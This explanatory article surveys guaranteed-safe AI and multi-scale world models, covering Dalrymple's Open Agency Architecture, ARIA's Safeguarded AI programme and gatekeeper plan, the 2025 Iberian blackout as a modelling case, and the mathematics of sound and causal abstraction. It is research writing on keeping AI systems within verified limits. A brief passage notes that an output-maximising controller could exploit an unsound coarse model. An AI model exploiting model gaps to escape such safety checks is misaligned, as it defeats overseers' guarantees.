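# Multi-scale world models for guaranteed-safe AI, and whether they are feasible

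## What is a multi-scale world model, and why would a safety proof need one?

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, such as a proof that a system stays within set limits or a proven ceiling on the probability of harm. Any such guarantee depends on a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A multi-scale world model consists of several descriptions of the same system, at different sizes and speeds, with stated relations between them. For an electricity grid, it might link equations for the current in a single converter to a forecast of the country's demand next winter. A safety proof needs a multi-scale model when the harm to be ruled out occurs at one scale and its causes lie at others.

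### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the guaranteed safe (GS) AI family of approaches. Besides the AI, a GS AI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the terms of the world model. The verifier checks the AI or its output against the specification, relative to the world model.

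An AI that dispatches power on an electricity grid decides every few minutes which power stations and batteries run, and at what output. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) uses this example to explain the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), still lists energy dispatch among its possible applications. A specification for the dispatcher might require that voltage never drop below a certain level, or that the grid always hold a set number of minutes of backup power. The world model contains the equations that link the AI's orders to voltages and reserves. The verifier looks for a proof that, under those equations, the orders meet the specification. If it finds none, the orders are not sent and a simpler, trusted controller runs the grid.

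A safety proof needs a world model because whether an AI's output causes harm depends on the state of the world. Engineers can already prove some things about software by examining only the software. For example, a proof that the dispatcher never orders a power station to exceed its rated output needs only the program and the list of ratings. That proof holds on any grid in any weather, so it has no bearing on whether the lights stay on. An order to shut down a gas plant is harmless on a mild Sunday but disastrous on a cold evening when a major line is out of service. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish input-output relations, which one can verify without a world model, from input-outcome relations, such as whether an order causes harm, which require one.

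The drawback is that the guarantee holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple openly accepts that the proof covers the AI only as long as its surroundings stay consistent with the mathematics.

The world model can be incomplete, though. It only has to describe things finely enough to express the specification and cover every effect of the AI that bears on the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposals, gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hard part was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers represented with three extra springs instead of modelling the rubber's molecules. The example shows that a useful model may need little detail. However, the springs had no certified limit on their error, so it remains open how much detail a proof would need.

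### How a rough model can support a proof

A *level* is one way of describing a system, with its own variables, size and time step. In a power grid, the voltage across a transistor at each microsecond belongs to one level, and a city's hourly consumption belongs to another. An *abstraction* is a coarser model that stands in for a finer one, with a map from fine states to coarse states. For example, a single figure for grid frequency can stand in for the separate speeds of several hundred generators, with a weighted average as the map.

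An abstraction discards information, so it often can't predict exactly what happens next. It can still support a safety proof if it is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and perhaps more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees. If the equipment is safe up to 60 degrees, that prediction is enough for the proof.

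The logic takes two lines. Let R be the set of all courses of events that the real grid could follow with the AI in charge, M the set that the model allows, and S the set that the specification accepts. The verifier proves that M lies inside S. If the model is a sound over-approximation, R lies inside M, and so R lies inside S as well. The first of these inclusions is a matter of mathematics, which a computer can check. The claim that R lies inside M is a matter of physics and evidence, and the verifier has no access to it. Most of the dispute over GS AI concerns this claim. (Between two models, one fine and one coarse, the corresponding claim is itself mathematical, and Dalrymple and colleagues state a formal condition for it.)

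A model can represent uncertainty in two ways. *Probabilistic uncertainty* assigns probabilities to possible events, such as a 2% chance that a given power station fails tomorrow. *Nondeterminism* allows a range of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, so a proof must hold for all of them. For example, a model might allow a household to draw anything from zero to ten kilowatts. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for human behaviour in particular. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and readable, and remark that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They also expect designers to vary the rigour within one system, using strong models of the engineering and weak models of the social surroundings.

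Every choice that a designer leaves open makes M larger. If too many are left open, M will contain disasters that could never happen, and the proof will fail or the bound will become worthless. A *vacuous guarantee* is a true bound too loose to be useful, such as "the probability of harm is at most 1". Small model errors can also lead to one when they accumulate over many steps. Suppose, following a simple example in Dalrymple and colleagues, that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, and that the AI provably satisfies the specification for n steps within the model. Then we should expect it to satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A dispatcher that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. Even if ε is one in ten thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety over a year is only about 0.00003. To reach 99%, ε would have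 to be about one in ten million.

### Four levels of an electricity grid

For the dispatching AI, four levels matter most.

| Level | Typical time | What a model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Power electronics | microseconds | switching inside converters, instantaneous currents and voltages |
| Grid frequency | seconds | generator speeds, frequency, voltage across the network |
| Dispatch | minutes | output of each power station and battery, line flows, reserves |
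| Consumers and markets | hours to years | demand, prices, contracts, who depends on electricity and for what |

Power electronics convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current by switching transistors on and off very fast. The next two levels are easiest to see when a large power station fails. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence that follows. The remaining generators immediately give up some of their rotational energy, and the grid's frequency begins to fall. Automatic governors stop the fall within seconds. A slower control loop returns the frequency to normal over tens of seconds to minutes, and dispatch then reschedules the power stations at the lowest cost. Above these levels are electricity consumers and the markets where companies trade power.

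Grid engineers have long handled these levels one at a time. According to *On an Information and Control Architecture for Future Electric Energy Systems* (2022), they assume that the faster control loops have already settled by the time anything happens on the slower scale. Dall'Anese and colleagues call this separation of time scales the foundation of bulk power system operation.

The AI's specification might be "no prolonged blackout that harms people". A formal version would limit the probability of such a blackout, and Ammann suggests measuring it against what would have happened had the AI done nothing. Any version of this condition involves all four levels, as the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows. No AI controlled that grid, but an AI dispatcher's world model would have had to include everything that went wrong on it.

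Part of the trouble lay in the power electronics. Large oscillations ran through the grid that morning, and the official investigation classified them as converter-driven instability, according to Agora Energiewende, a German think tank. In this kind of instability, the control systems of many electronic devices react to one another and make the swings worse, which can happen even when no single device is faulty. Operators damped the oscillations, but their measures left the transmission lines carrying less power, and lightly loaded lines run at higher voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. The collapse began at 12:32:57, when generators producing 355 megawatts in Granada disconnected. Badajoz lost 727 megawatts nineteen seconds later, and five provinces lost another 928 megawatts one second after that.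 High voltage was disconnecting generators, which raised the voltage further. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had opened. Automatic schemes cut off customers to stabilize the frequency, but this could not correct the high voltage.

The level of dispatch matters because Spain had equipment to lower the voltage but was not using all of it. At 12:32, about 58% of its shunt reactors, the coils that do this, were connected. Operators switched them by hand and had no time to connect the rest. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that fewer power stations able to control voltage were scheduled than at any other time in 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in the matter, sponsored that review. It attributes the schedule partly to the market, and adds that schedule changes at the top of each trading hour have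 contributed to oscillations in the past. Here the slowest level acts on a much faster one. Incentives also mattered, as ENTSO-E notes that conventional generators faced no economic consequence for missing their voltage-support target.

No electrical variable corresponds to "harms people". In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) compared deaths with the number that a statistical model predicted for the same days without a blackout. For Spain, they estimate 167 extra deaths over the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. Officials had confirmed seven. Over the whole week, the excess is no longer distinguishable from zero, perhaps because some of those who died were already close to death. Of the eight deaths that officials reported across Spain and Portugal, four came from causes such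 as fumes and fires, when people improvised light, heat or power at home. The study found no clear excess in Portugal, which also lost power. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest the length of the outage, the frailty of the population, the organisation of elderly care and backup power as possible reasons. Much the same electrical event can therefore affect two populations differently, and a world model that covers only the electrical system cannot express the specification.

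### Why one model will not do

Describing everything at the finest level and deriving the coarser facts from it is possible in principle but can take too much computation. *A Nested Heterogeneous Multiscale Framework for Power System Dynamic Simulation* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In a detailed model of a grid's currents and voltages, the fastest process sets the time step, so simulating a few minutes takes tens of millions of steps, and a year would take more than a trillion. The paper's framework skips the quiet stretches by moving between three levels, and it runs 15 to 18 times faster than full simulation on a standard 39-node test network. That helps an engineer who wants to study ten minutes, but it would shorten a year-long simulation by only a little over one order of magnitude.

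Simulation is also easier than proof, because one run follows one course of events from one starting point, while a proof has to cover every pattern of demand, every failure and every order the AI might give. Even the most detailed electrical model contains no people. Modelling the underlying physics would not add them, since even a perfect model of physical dynamics leaves out facts about the particular state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on what human cells happen to be like.

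A single coarse model fails for the opposite reason. If it tracks only whether supply equals demand, it leaves out voltage and so cannot represent a cascade of overvoltage trips. Dall'Anese and colleagues report the same tension in ordinary engineering practice. Detailed models are typically too complex for analysing the stability of a whole network, and simple ones can omit essential phenomena, so designers use a hierarchy of models. They design a controller with a simple model, test it with a detailed one, and go back to the simple model if the test shows that it left something out. This is good practice for a tested controller, but a proof needs more, because the relation between the two models becomes a step in the argument. A gap in that step invalidates the guarantee, however careful the work on each model.

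Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build large world models in this layered way, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. It is less clear whether this approach works for a grid, or for anything else with people in it. Huang and colleagues observe that once a grid has many converters, its fast and slow variables are coupled, and that a clean separation between them is hard to write down and shifts with operating conditions. The feasibility of multi-scale world models therefore depends on whether the levels can be joined soundly, so that what someone proves at one level carries over to the next, and whether the resulting guarantee is still tight enough to be useful after every level has added its own margin for what it leaves out.

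## Who has proposed building one, and how have the plans changed?

In December 2022, David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) posted the most ambitious plan for a multi-scale world model, a draft titled *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system that could end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which somebody might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. A model for that purpose would have to cover a large part of the world. Later plans at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) are much less ambitious.

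### The Open Agency Architecture

The architecture separates three jobs: learning a world model and finding out what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Dalrymple cited MuZero, a Google DeepMind game-playing system that learns a model and plans with it, as a sign that this separation need not make an AI weaker. However, MuZero's developers did not train its model to be readable, and Dalrymple's plan depends on a model that people understand. He listed the hypotheses that would have to be true for the plan to work, three of which match the three parts of a GS AI guarantee.

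The *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that developers could train a purely descriptive world model that captures enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period. A group of people would also have to understand the whole model, the way scientists understand existing science.

The *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which is about the specification, holds that people could list some understandable features of a course of events such that humanity very probably survives if all of them stay near zero, and that keeping them there is feasible. Dalrymple wanted limits on the most important bad outcomes and a minimum of good ones, not a formal account of everything that people value. He compared these to the bright lines that laws draw.

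The *Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis* is that the verifier, an algorithm, could prove high-confidence bounds on how an AI behaves within the model, and that this could become possible soon enough for developers to want to switch to it. Other AI systems could speed up the search for a proof, and their mistakes could only waste computing time, not make a false proof pass.

Dalrymple found all of these plausible. He also argued that if one of them failed, people would notice before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for model checking, since nobody would deploy the AI without a proof. It is less convincing for Scientific Sufficiency, because a model that leaves out some mechanism can still support a valid proof. Dalrymple proposed AI services that search for sequences of events that the model allows but people would find very surprising.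 These would expose behaviour that the model wrongly permits, but the dangerous error for a safety proof is ruling out behaviour that can actually happen.

AI services would draft the parts of such a model, and people would review them much as programmers review one another's code. Dalrymple found it encouraging that, by his account, at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of code at Google.

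The best-known picture of the model's levels comes from a reader's comment under the post, not from Dalrymple. The commenter, who had discussed the plan with him, applied it to a thought experiment in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and do nothing else of consequence. People would first make a "herculean effort" to build a model that runs from quantum chemistry at the lowest level to strawberries and plates at the top. The model needs the lowest level because the AI would have to manipulate living cells, which takes chemistry. It needs the higher levels because "does nothing else of consequence" has no meaning in chemical terms.

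The verifier would then treat this model as a convex set of probabilistic models, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. For instance, a convex set that includes forecasts of a 10% and a 30% chance of rain also includes every forecast in between. The proof must show that the AI does its task, with high probability, under every model in the set. If the AI's plan would secretly do harm, the hope is that at least one model in the set shows the harm at the top level, which would make the proof fail.

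It is hard to decide how much any model that leaves choices open should allow. A set of possibilities large enough to include reality may also include freak events, such as every molecule in a room moving the same way, and then no plan will pass. The commenter said that this choice is much of the work, and that if the method can work at all, someone should be able to demonstrate it on a toy problem. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and said that such a demonstration was on his list.

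### Composing models as physics does

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should build powerful AI that provably meets their requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both men, cite that paper for their proposal to build world models in layers, as physicists do with fluids, molecules and atoms. This is meant to keep the amount of computation manageable, because nobody then has to compute a fluid's behaviour from its particles each time.

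The comparison with physics is only partly encouraging. Physicists established these links one at a time, and each holds only under certain conditions. For example, the usual equations for a fluid fail in a gas so thin that its molecules rarely collide, so a proof that relied on them would also have to show that the gas never gets that thin. The sequence from particles to fluids also ends at fluids and doesn't reach electricity markets or hospital patients.

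### Six levels of world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. (These levels are grades of rigour. They have nothing to do with the levels of description within a model.)

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and in the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
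| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it takes human-made models seriously enough |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted by machine learning, that human experts audit in full |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

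Level 5 suits properties that do not concern outcomes, such as the rule that a dispatcher must never order a power station to exceed its rated output.

Level 4 is the most demanding way to prove something about outcomes. For an electricity grid, it would take a chain of proofs that starts with the physics of semiconductors and electromagnetic fields and continues through converters and grid frequency to dispatch. Each proof would have to show that the coarser model is a sound over-approximation of the finer one. Dalrymple and colleagues call this "very ambitious" and expect it to require an immense amount of computation. They are less worried that physics is unfinished, because current theories seem to be completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. However, the specification would also have to require that the AI never move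 the system outside the domain where the theories hold.

They also place models that engineers write by hand, such as those behind aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because engineers trust such a model on the basis of understanding its assumptions and testing it, rather than a proof that it follows from the laws of physics.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect models of people to be less rigorous than models of machines, so they let the parts of one system be at different levels. The sensors might be at level 5 and social behaviour much lower. This makes the proposal more practical, but a guarantee is only as good as the weakest part it relies on. If the specification forbids blackouts that harm people, a flawless model of the converters cannot make up for a doubtful model of who depends on electricity at home.

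Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author, proposes training a neural network to learn a probability distribution over many possible explanatory theories, rather than having people build a single model and prove the links between its levels. The distribution is written P(T | D), where T is a theory and D is the data. Each theory can be a structured causal model, and its weight depends on how well it explains the evidence. Training could favour theories that translate into ordinary language and back with little loss, so that people can inspect them. Dalrymple and colleagues put this approach at level 2, or at level 4 if the result passes further checks. Its main attraction is that it addresses a common fault of machine learning, confident errors in new situations. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because the network only approximates the right distribution and gives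 no weight to theories it cannot represent. More computation should bring the approximation closer.

All of these approaches face the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the scenarios in which humanity loses control of AI usually involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably. They reason that if an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct its course along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The planner's model may also be unreadable to people. Their better reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

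### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a public funder of high-risk research, gave Dalrymple the chance to try a smaller version. He published the thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme in February 2024 and later revised it as *Safeguarded AI: Constructing safety by design*. He now wanted a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing a grid, managing a supply chain or improving clinical trials, instead of a model broad enough to end the acute risk period. The plan centred on a *gatekeeper*, an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits.

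Dalrymple still hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade rival developers to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they might agree to this if the research took less than 15 years and these systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

Even in a narrow domain, the world model had to cover every causal pathway by which the AI might do harm, and those pathways cross between fields. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the pattern of demand on the power grid, and a vaccine research project changes the epidemic. To forecast demand, the grid's model would therefore need input from a model of the epidemic, which would need input from a model of the research.

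Specialists write their models in different kinds of mathematics. An electrical engineer may use differential equations, while an epidemiologist may use random transitions between healthy and infected. Dalrymple proposed a common modelling language that could express all of these models and connect them. It had to handle continuous and discrete quantities, and both probabilistic uncertainty and nondeterminism. Its designers would supply a framework, and human experts with AI assistants would fill it in. He did not want the designers to fix a list of the kinds of things that exist, because he thought the world was too complex for any such list. Such a language can ensure that two models fit together, for instance that one produces the quantity the other takes as input. It cannot establish that a model's claims are true, so evidence is still needed to show, for example, that a lockdown lowers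 electricity demand by the stated amount.

The programme had three technical areas. The first would build the language and the tools for checking proofs. The second, machine learning, would adapt leading AI models to help write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. The third would use the results in applications that met certain conditions, such as being predictable in principle. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple had already relaxed one requirement by accepting estimates of risk that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided the method also searched for worst cases.

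### The change of direction

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it was abandoning the machine-learning area. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supported that impression. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the needed skills without a dedicated team, and thought that, more likely than not, he would have selected none of the applicants. According to Ammann, ARIA moved the £18 million meant for this work into tooling.

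Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. According to ARIA's programme page, the call was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. The demonstration made most sense while it was still possible that developers would not release high-risk AI openly, but ARIA concluded that events had ruled this out. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director.

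Ammann's thesis of May 2026 adds a political reason. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where AI is strengthening attackers and the need is urgent. Dalrymple had given two further reasons for favouring information technology: results come faster there, and people will need good tools to oversee research that AI systems do. He suggested a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that now serve power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

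This kind of project still concerns the grid, but it needs a far smaller world model. A proof about a firewall requires a description of the software, the messages it receives and perhaps the processor that runs it, but not a forecast of the weather or household demand.

Ammann suggests that for scientific models, in fields such as epidemiology, climate and macroeconomics, the goal of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Evidence in these fields comes from many kinds of sources, and the causal structure is uncertain. The shift seems to mean that a verifier would check that the parts of a model agree with one another and with the data, without certifying that the model is right. For example, a model of an epidemic and a model of hospital admissions would have to agree on how many people fall seriously ill each week. Such checks would catch many mistakes, but two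 models can agree and both be wrong, so consistency alone cannot put an upper bound on the probability of harm.

These changes don't show that the original idea failed. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area before choosing a team, and the call for cyber-physical applications before it opened, so nobody had tried to build the full system and found it impossible. ARIA says its conviction in the vision "remains unchanged". A funder could be expected to say so, but its stated reasons concern the pace of AI and the politics around it, not any obstacle in the modelling. The change does make it harder to find out whether multi-scale models are feasible, because the programme's planned test on physical systems at scale is now at best delayed.

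The theoretical work continues, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the agency still asks its theory teams for languages that can "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". Ammann compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. Her list of possible uses includes energy dispatch, epidemics and supply chains. The smaller application projects that ARIA had already funded are also running to their planned end. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. Most of the new money for applications goes to software and hardware security, with £22 million for eight projects. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised a further call, with a cut-off of 31 October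 2026, that offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

Fernando Rosas of the University of Sussex leads an active theory project that directly addresses how to join levels, "A Computational Mechanics Approach to World Models via Multi-Scale Compositional Abstractions". *AI in a vat* (2025), a paper on the limits of efficient world modelling, acknowledges the programme's support for Rosas. The most relevant later work is *From monoliths to modules* (2025), by Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, including Rosas. It shows how to split one large world model into smaller interacting ones, and when a modeller can drop some parts without changing the predictions for the rest.

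Their running example is an imaginary Mars rover. The rover's motor commands affect its camera images only by changing its position, so navigation is a separate module. Weather is another, because nothing the rover does affects it. Battery and temperature share a module, because the heater drains the battery and the cold makes it less efficient. By day, when power is plentiful and the aim is to reach a certain place, the modeller can discard everything except navigation. At night the rover stands still and has to survive the cold, so the modeller drops navigation and keeps the other two modules.

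The example shows that the right simplification depends on the question, and that some parts of a system cannot be separated. However, Boyd and colleagues cover only feedforward networks, in which a module's outputs never affect its own later inputs, and leave loops for future work. Electricity grids are full of loops, such as the one in the Iberian blackout, where high voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further.

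## When can one level of description soundly replace another?

Boyd and colleagues split a model into parts that sit side by side, but a multi-scale model also needs relations between different descriptions of the same thing. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition under which a proof about the coarse description also covers the fine one. The condition is that the coarse model soundly over-approximates the fine model, in the same way that a model can soundly over-approximate reality.

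### The condition for a sound abstraction

Let f take each fine state to the fine states that can follow it, and let g take each coarse state to the coarse states that the model allows next. Let a be the map from fine states to coarse ones. The abstraction is sound if, from every fine state, stepping the fine system and then abstracting never gives a result that the coarse model does not allow. In symbols,

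f then a ⪯ a then g,

where ⪯ means that the left side allows nothing that the right side rules out. (Dalrymple and colleagues let f and g return probabilities for the next state, and let a return several coarse states for one fine state, but the idea is the same.)

Suppose a coarse model of a power grid tracks only the average speed of the generators, which currently corresponds to 50 hertz. Every generator might be running at exactly that speed. Alternatively, the northern generators might be running slightly fast and the southern ones slightly slow, so that a few seconds later the swing between them makes a protective relay open the line joining the two regions. The coarse model represents both states identically, so to be sound it must allow for the line opening whenever the average is 50 hertz. Adding a variable for the difference between north and south could avoid this, but would make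 the model larger.

If the condition holds for every single step, it holds for any number of steps, because the coarse states allowed after each step include the real one, and the next step starts from all of them. The condition is hard to meet because it must hold from every fine state, including combinations of faults that no engineer has seen, and a single exception breaks the proof. It may also have to hold over long steps. For example, one five-minute step of a dispatch model has to cover 300 million microseconds of switching in the power electronics.

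If a coarse model is sound, any property proved to hold in every course of events it allows also holds in the fine system. A proof that something is possible in the coarse model does not carry over, because the model may allow events that never happen in the fine system.

| Statement proved in the coarse model | Does it hold in the fine system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage never drops below the limit | Yes | The coarse model includes every real course of events |
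| The probability of a blackout is at most 1% | Yes | The coarse model's worst case is at least as bad as the real one |
| A blackout is possible | Not necessarily | The blackout may occur only in the behaviour that the abstraction added |
| Operators have a way to restore supply within an hour | Not necessarily | The fine system may rule out the recovery that the coarse model allows |
| An eavesdropper cannot tell which of two messages someone sent | Not necessarily | The fine system may lack the alternative course of events that would hide the message |

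Safety specifications mostly forbid things, so they tend to carry over from one level of description to the other. Fallback plans are harder to carry over because they depend on something being possible. For example, a proof that a backup controller can always bring the grid to rest needs a stronger relation between the two levels than a proof that something never happens.

### What merging two states costs

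A machine with two normal states, A and B, might have a 0.1% chance of failing at each step in A and a 1% chance in B. A coarse model merges A and B into a single state, "working". If the model gives this state the average failure rate, 0.55%, it predicts a 42% chance of failure over 100 steps (1 − 0.9945¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.42). But if a controller keeps the machine in B throughout, the actual chance is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The coarse model breaks the soundness condition because it allows only a 0.55% chance of failure per step, while the chance in B is 1%. A controller could cause this without malice, since B might be the faster setting, which an AI that maximises output would soon find.

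The merger would lose nothing if A and B had the same failure rate. This is the idea of *exact lumpability* in Markov chains, which are systems where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. A grouping of the states is exactly lumpable if all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to each other group. The coarse model is then a Markov chain too, and its predictions are exactly right wherever the system starts.

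In a weaker version, the coarse model is right only from certain starting conditions. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the machine starts in A or B, and decides again after every step. Then 0.55% is the correct failure rate at each step, and 42% is the correct total over 100 steps. But if half the machines in a factory always stay in A and the other half in B, 36% of all the machines will fail within 100 steps, because those in B tend to fail early and leave a safer group behind. The average model is therefore right for only one pattern of use, and a controller that chooses the state can depart from that pattern at any time.

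A sound model can keep the merger if it gives the working state a range of failure rates, from 0.1% to 1%, and leaves open which rate applies at each step. The verifier can then prove only that the chance of failure over 100 steps is between about 10% and 63%. This range holds for every controller, but it may be too wide to be useful. If the specification allows a 20% chance of failure, the verifier can't prove that a controller meets it, even one that always keeps the machine in A and so meets it easily.

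To tighten the range, the modeller can either separate A from B again, which gives up the abstraction, or add a fact about the fine system. Suppose engineers can prove that the cooling system keeps the machine from spending more than 10 of any 100 steps in B. The coarse model can include that limit without tracking which state the machine is in, and the upper bound falls from 63% to 17%. The limit cannot be derived from the coarse model, and in general the bounds of a sound abstraction can only be as tight as the facts proved about the level below allow.

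### Models that agree approximately

Exact lumpability is rare in physical systems, where two states hardly ever have exactly the same failure rate. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) call exact relations "restrictive and not robust" for systems that interact with the physical world, and develop approximate ones.

Their main notion is *approximate bisimulation*. Two systems are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their states can be paired so that the observable quantities of paired states, such as the frequency, differ by at most ε, and whatever either system does next, the other has a move that leads to another pair. Two systems that start in paired states can then stay within ε of each other for as long as they run. When ε is zero, this becomes ordinary bisimulation, in which the observations match exactly.

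A safety proof can allow for the error by adding a margin. Suppose the specification requires a frequency above 49.5 hertz and ε is 0.05 hertz. If the verifier proves that the coarse model stays above 49.55 hertz, the fine system stays above 49.5. This only requires the coarse model to match the fine system's moves, not the reverse. Widening every coarse prediction by ε turns the approximate model into a sound over-approximation.

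Because infinitely many pairs of states can't be checked one by one, Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, use functions similar to Lyapunov functions, the standard tool for proving that a system is stable. For linear systems with bounded disturbances, such a function gives each pair of states a number that is at least as large as the gap between their observations and can be kept from growing as the systems move. If the number starts below ε, the gap can be kept below ε. The function is a *certificate*, which is hard to find but easy to check.

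Approximate models of this kind exist for a fairly large class of systems. According to *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007), a nonlinear control system has one, at whatever precision the designer chooses, if trajectories from different starting points converge under the same inputs, so that old errors fade. Each state of the coarse model stands for a small region of the real state space. A computer can search the model for a controller and then translate the result into a controller for the real system, as *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) explains. The main limitation is the number of states. With 100 regions per variable, ten variables give 10²⁰ states, and a national grid has many thousands of variables.

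The translation fails if the search for a controller treats an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind, as something the controller can choose. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) notes that controllers designed on the earlier kind of model do not transfer to a system with disturbances, so it uses a stricter relation that separates disturbances from the controller's choices.

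For random processes, the corresponding measures compare probabilities. *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes* (Abate, 2011) surveys them. A small difference per step can grow large over many steps. For example, A and B differ by 0.9 percentage points at each step but by 54 points after 100 steps.

### Coarse variables and interventions

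A coarse variable that predicts well can still be a poor guide to action, which matters because an AI system acts on the world as well as predicting it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as an important cause of heart disease. In the paper's simplified picture, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. If one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount, both raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart. Accordingly, some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it.

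An instruction to change total cholesterol is therefore incomplete. Suppose a patient has 130 units of LDL, 50 of HDL and 20 of a third kind, VLDL, for a total of 200. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that setting the total to a higher value contradicts the other numbers unless one also states which of them changes. If the new total is 240, LDL could rise to 170, HDL to 90, or VLDL to 60. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that in one version of the example, no causal arrow between total cholesterol and heart disease, in either direction, gives a valid model.

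Electricity dispatch has variables like this. "Schedule another 1,000 megawatts" affects voltage differently depending on whether the power comes from stations that can control voltage. On the day of the Iberian blackout, unusually few such stations were scheduled, and a model that tracked only total megawatts would not have shown the shortage.

Rubenstein and colleagues define when a coarse causal model is consistent with a fine one. Let τ map fine states to coarse states, and let ω match each allowed intervention on the fine model with one on the coarse model. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if, for every allowed intervention i,

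τ(P_fine under i) = P_coarse under ω(i).

In words, intervening on the fine model and then abstracting gives the same probabilities as making the matching intervention on the coarse model. This resembles the soundness condition, but with equality in place of "allows no more than". The map ω must also respect composition, so that adding to a fine intervention never undoes part of the coarse one.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that this definition is too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω can hide real differences between two models. Its stricter definitions require agreement whatever the probabilities, and derive ω from τ instead of letting the modeller pick it. Beckers and Halpern expect the most useful case in practice to be *constructive abstraction*, in which the modeller sorts the fine variables into clusters and replaces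 each cluster with one coarse variable. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) makes the same criticism and builds on their definitions. Beckers and Halpern had conjectured that strict and constructive abstraction coincide apart from technical exceptions, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) has since given examples of abstractions that satisfy a strict definition without any such clusters.

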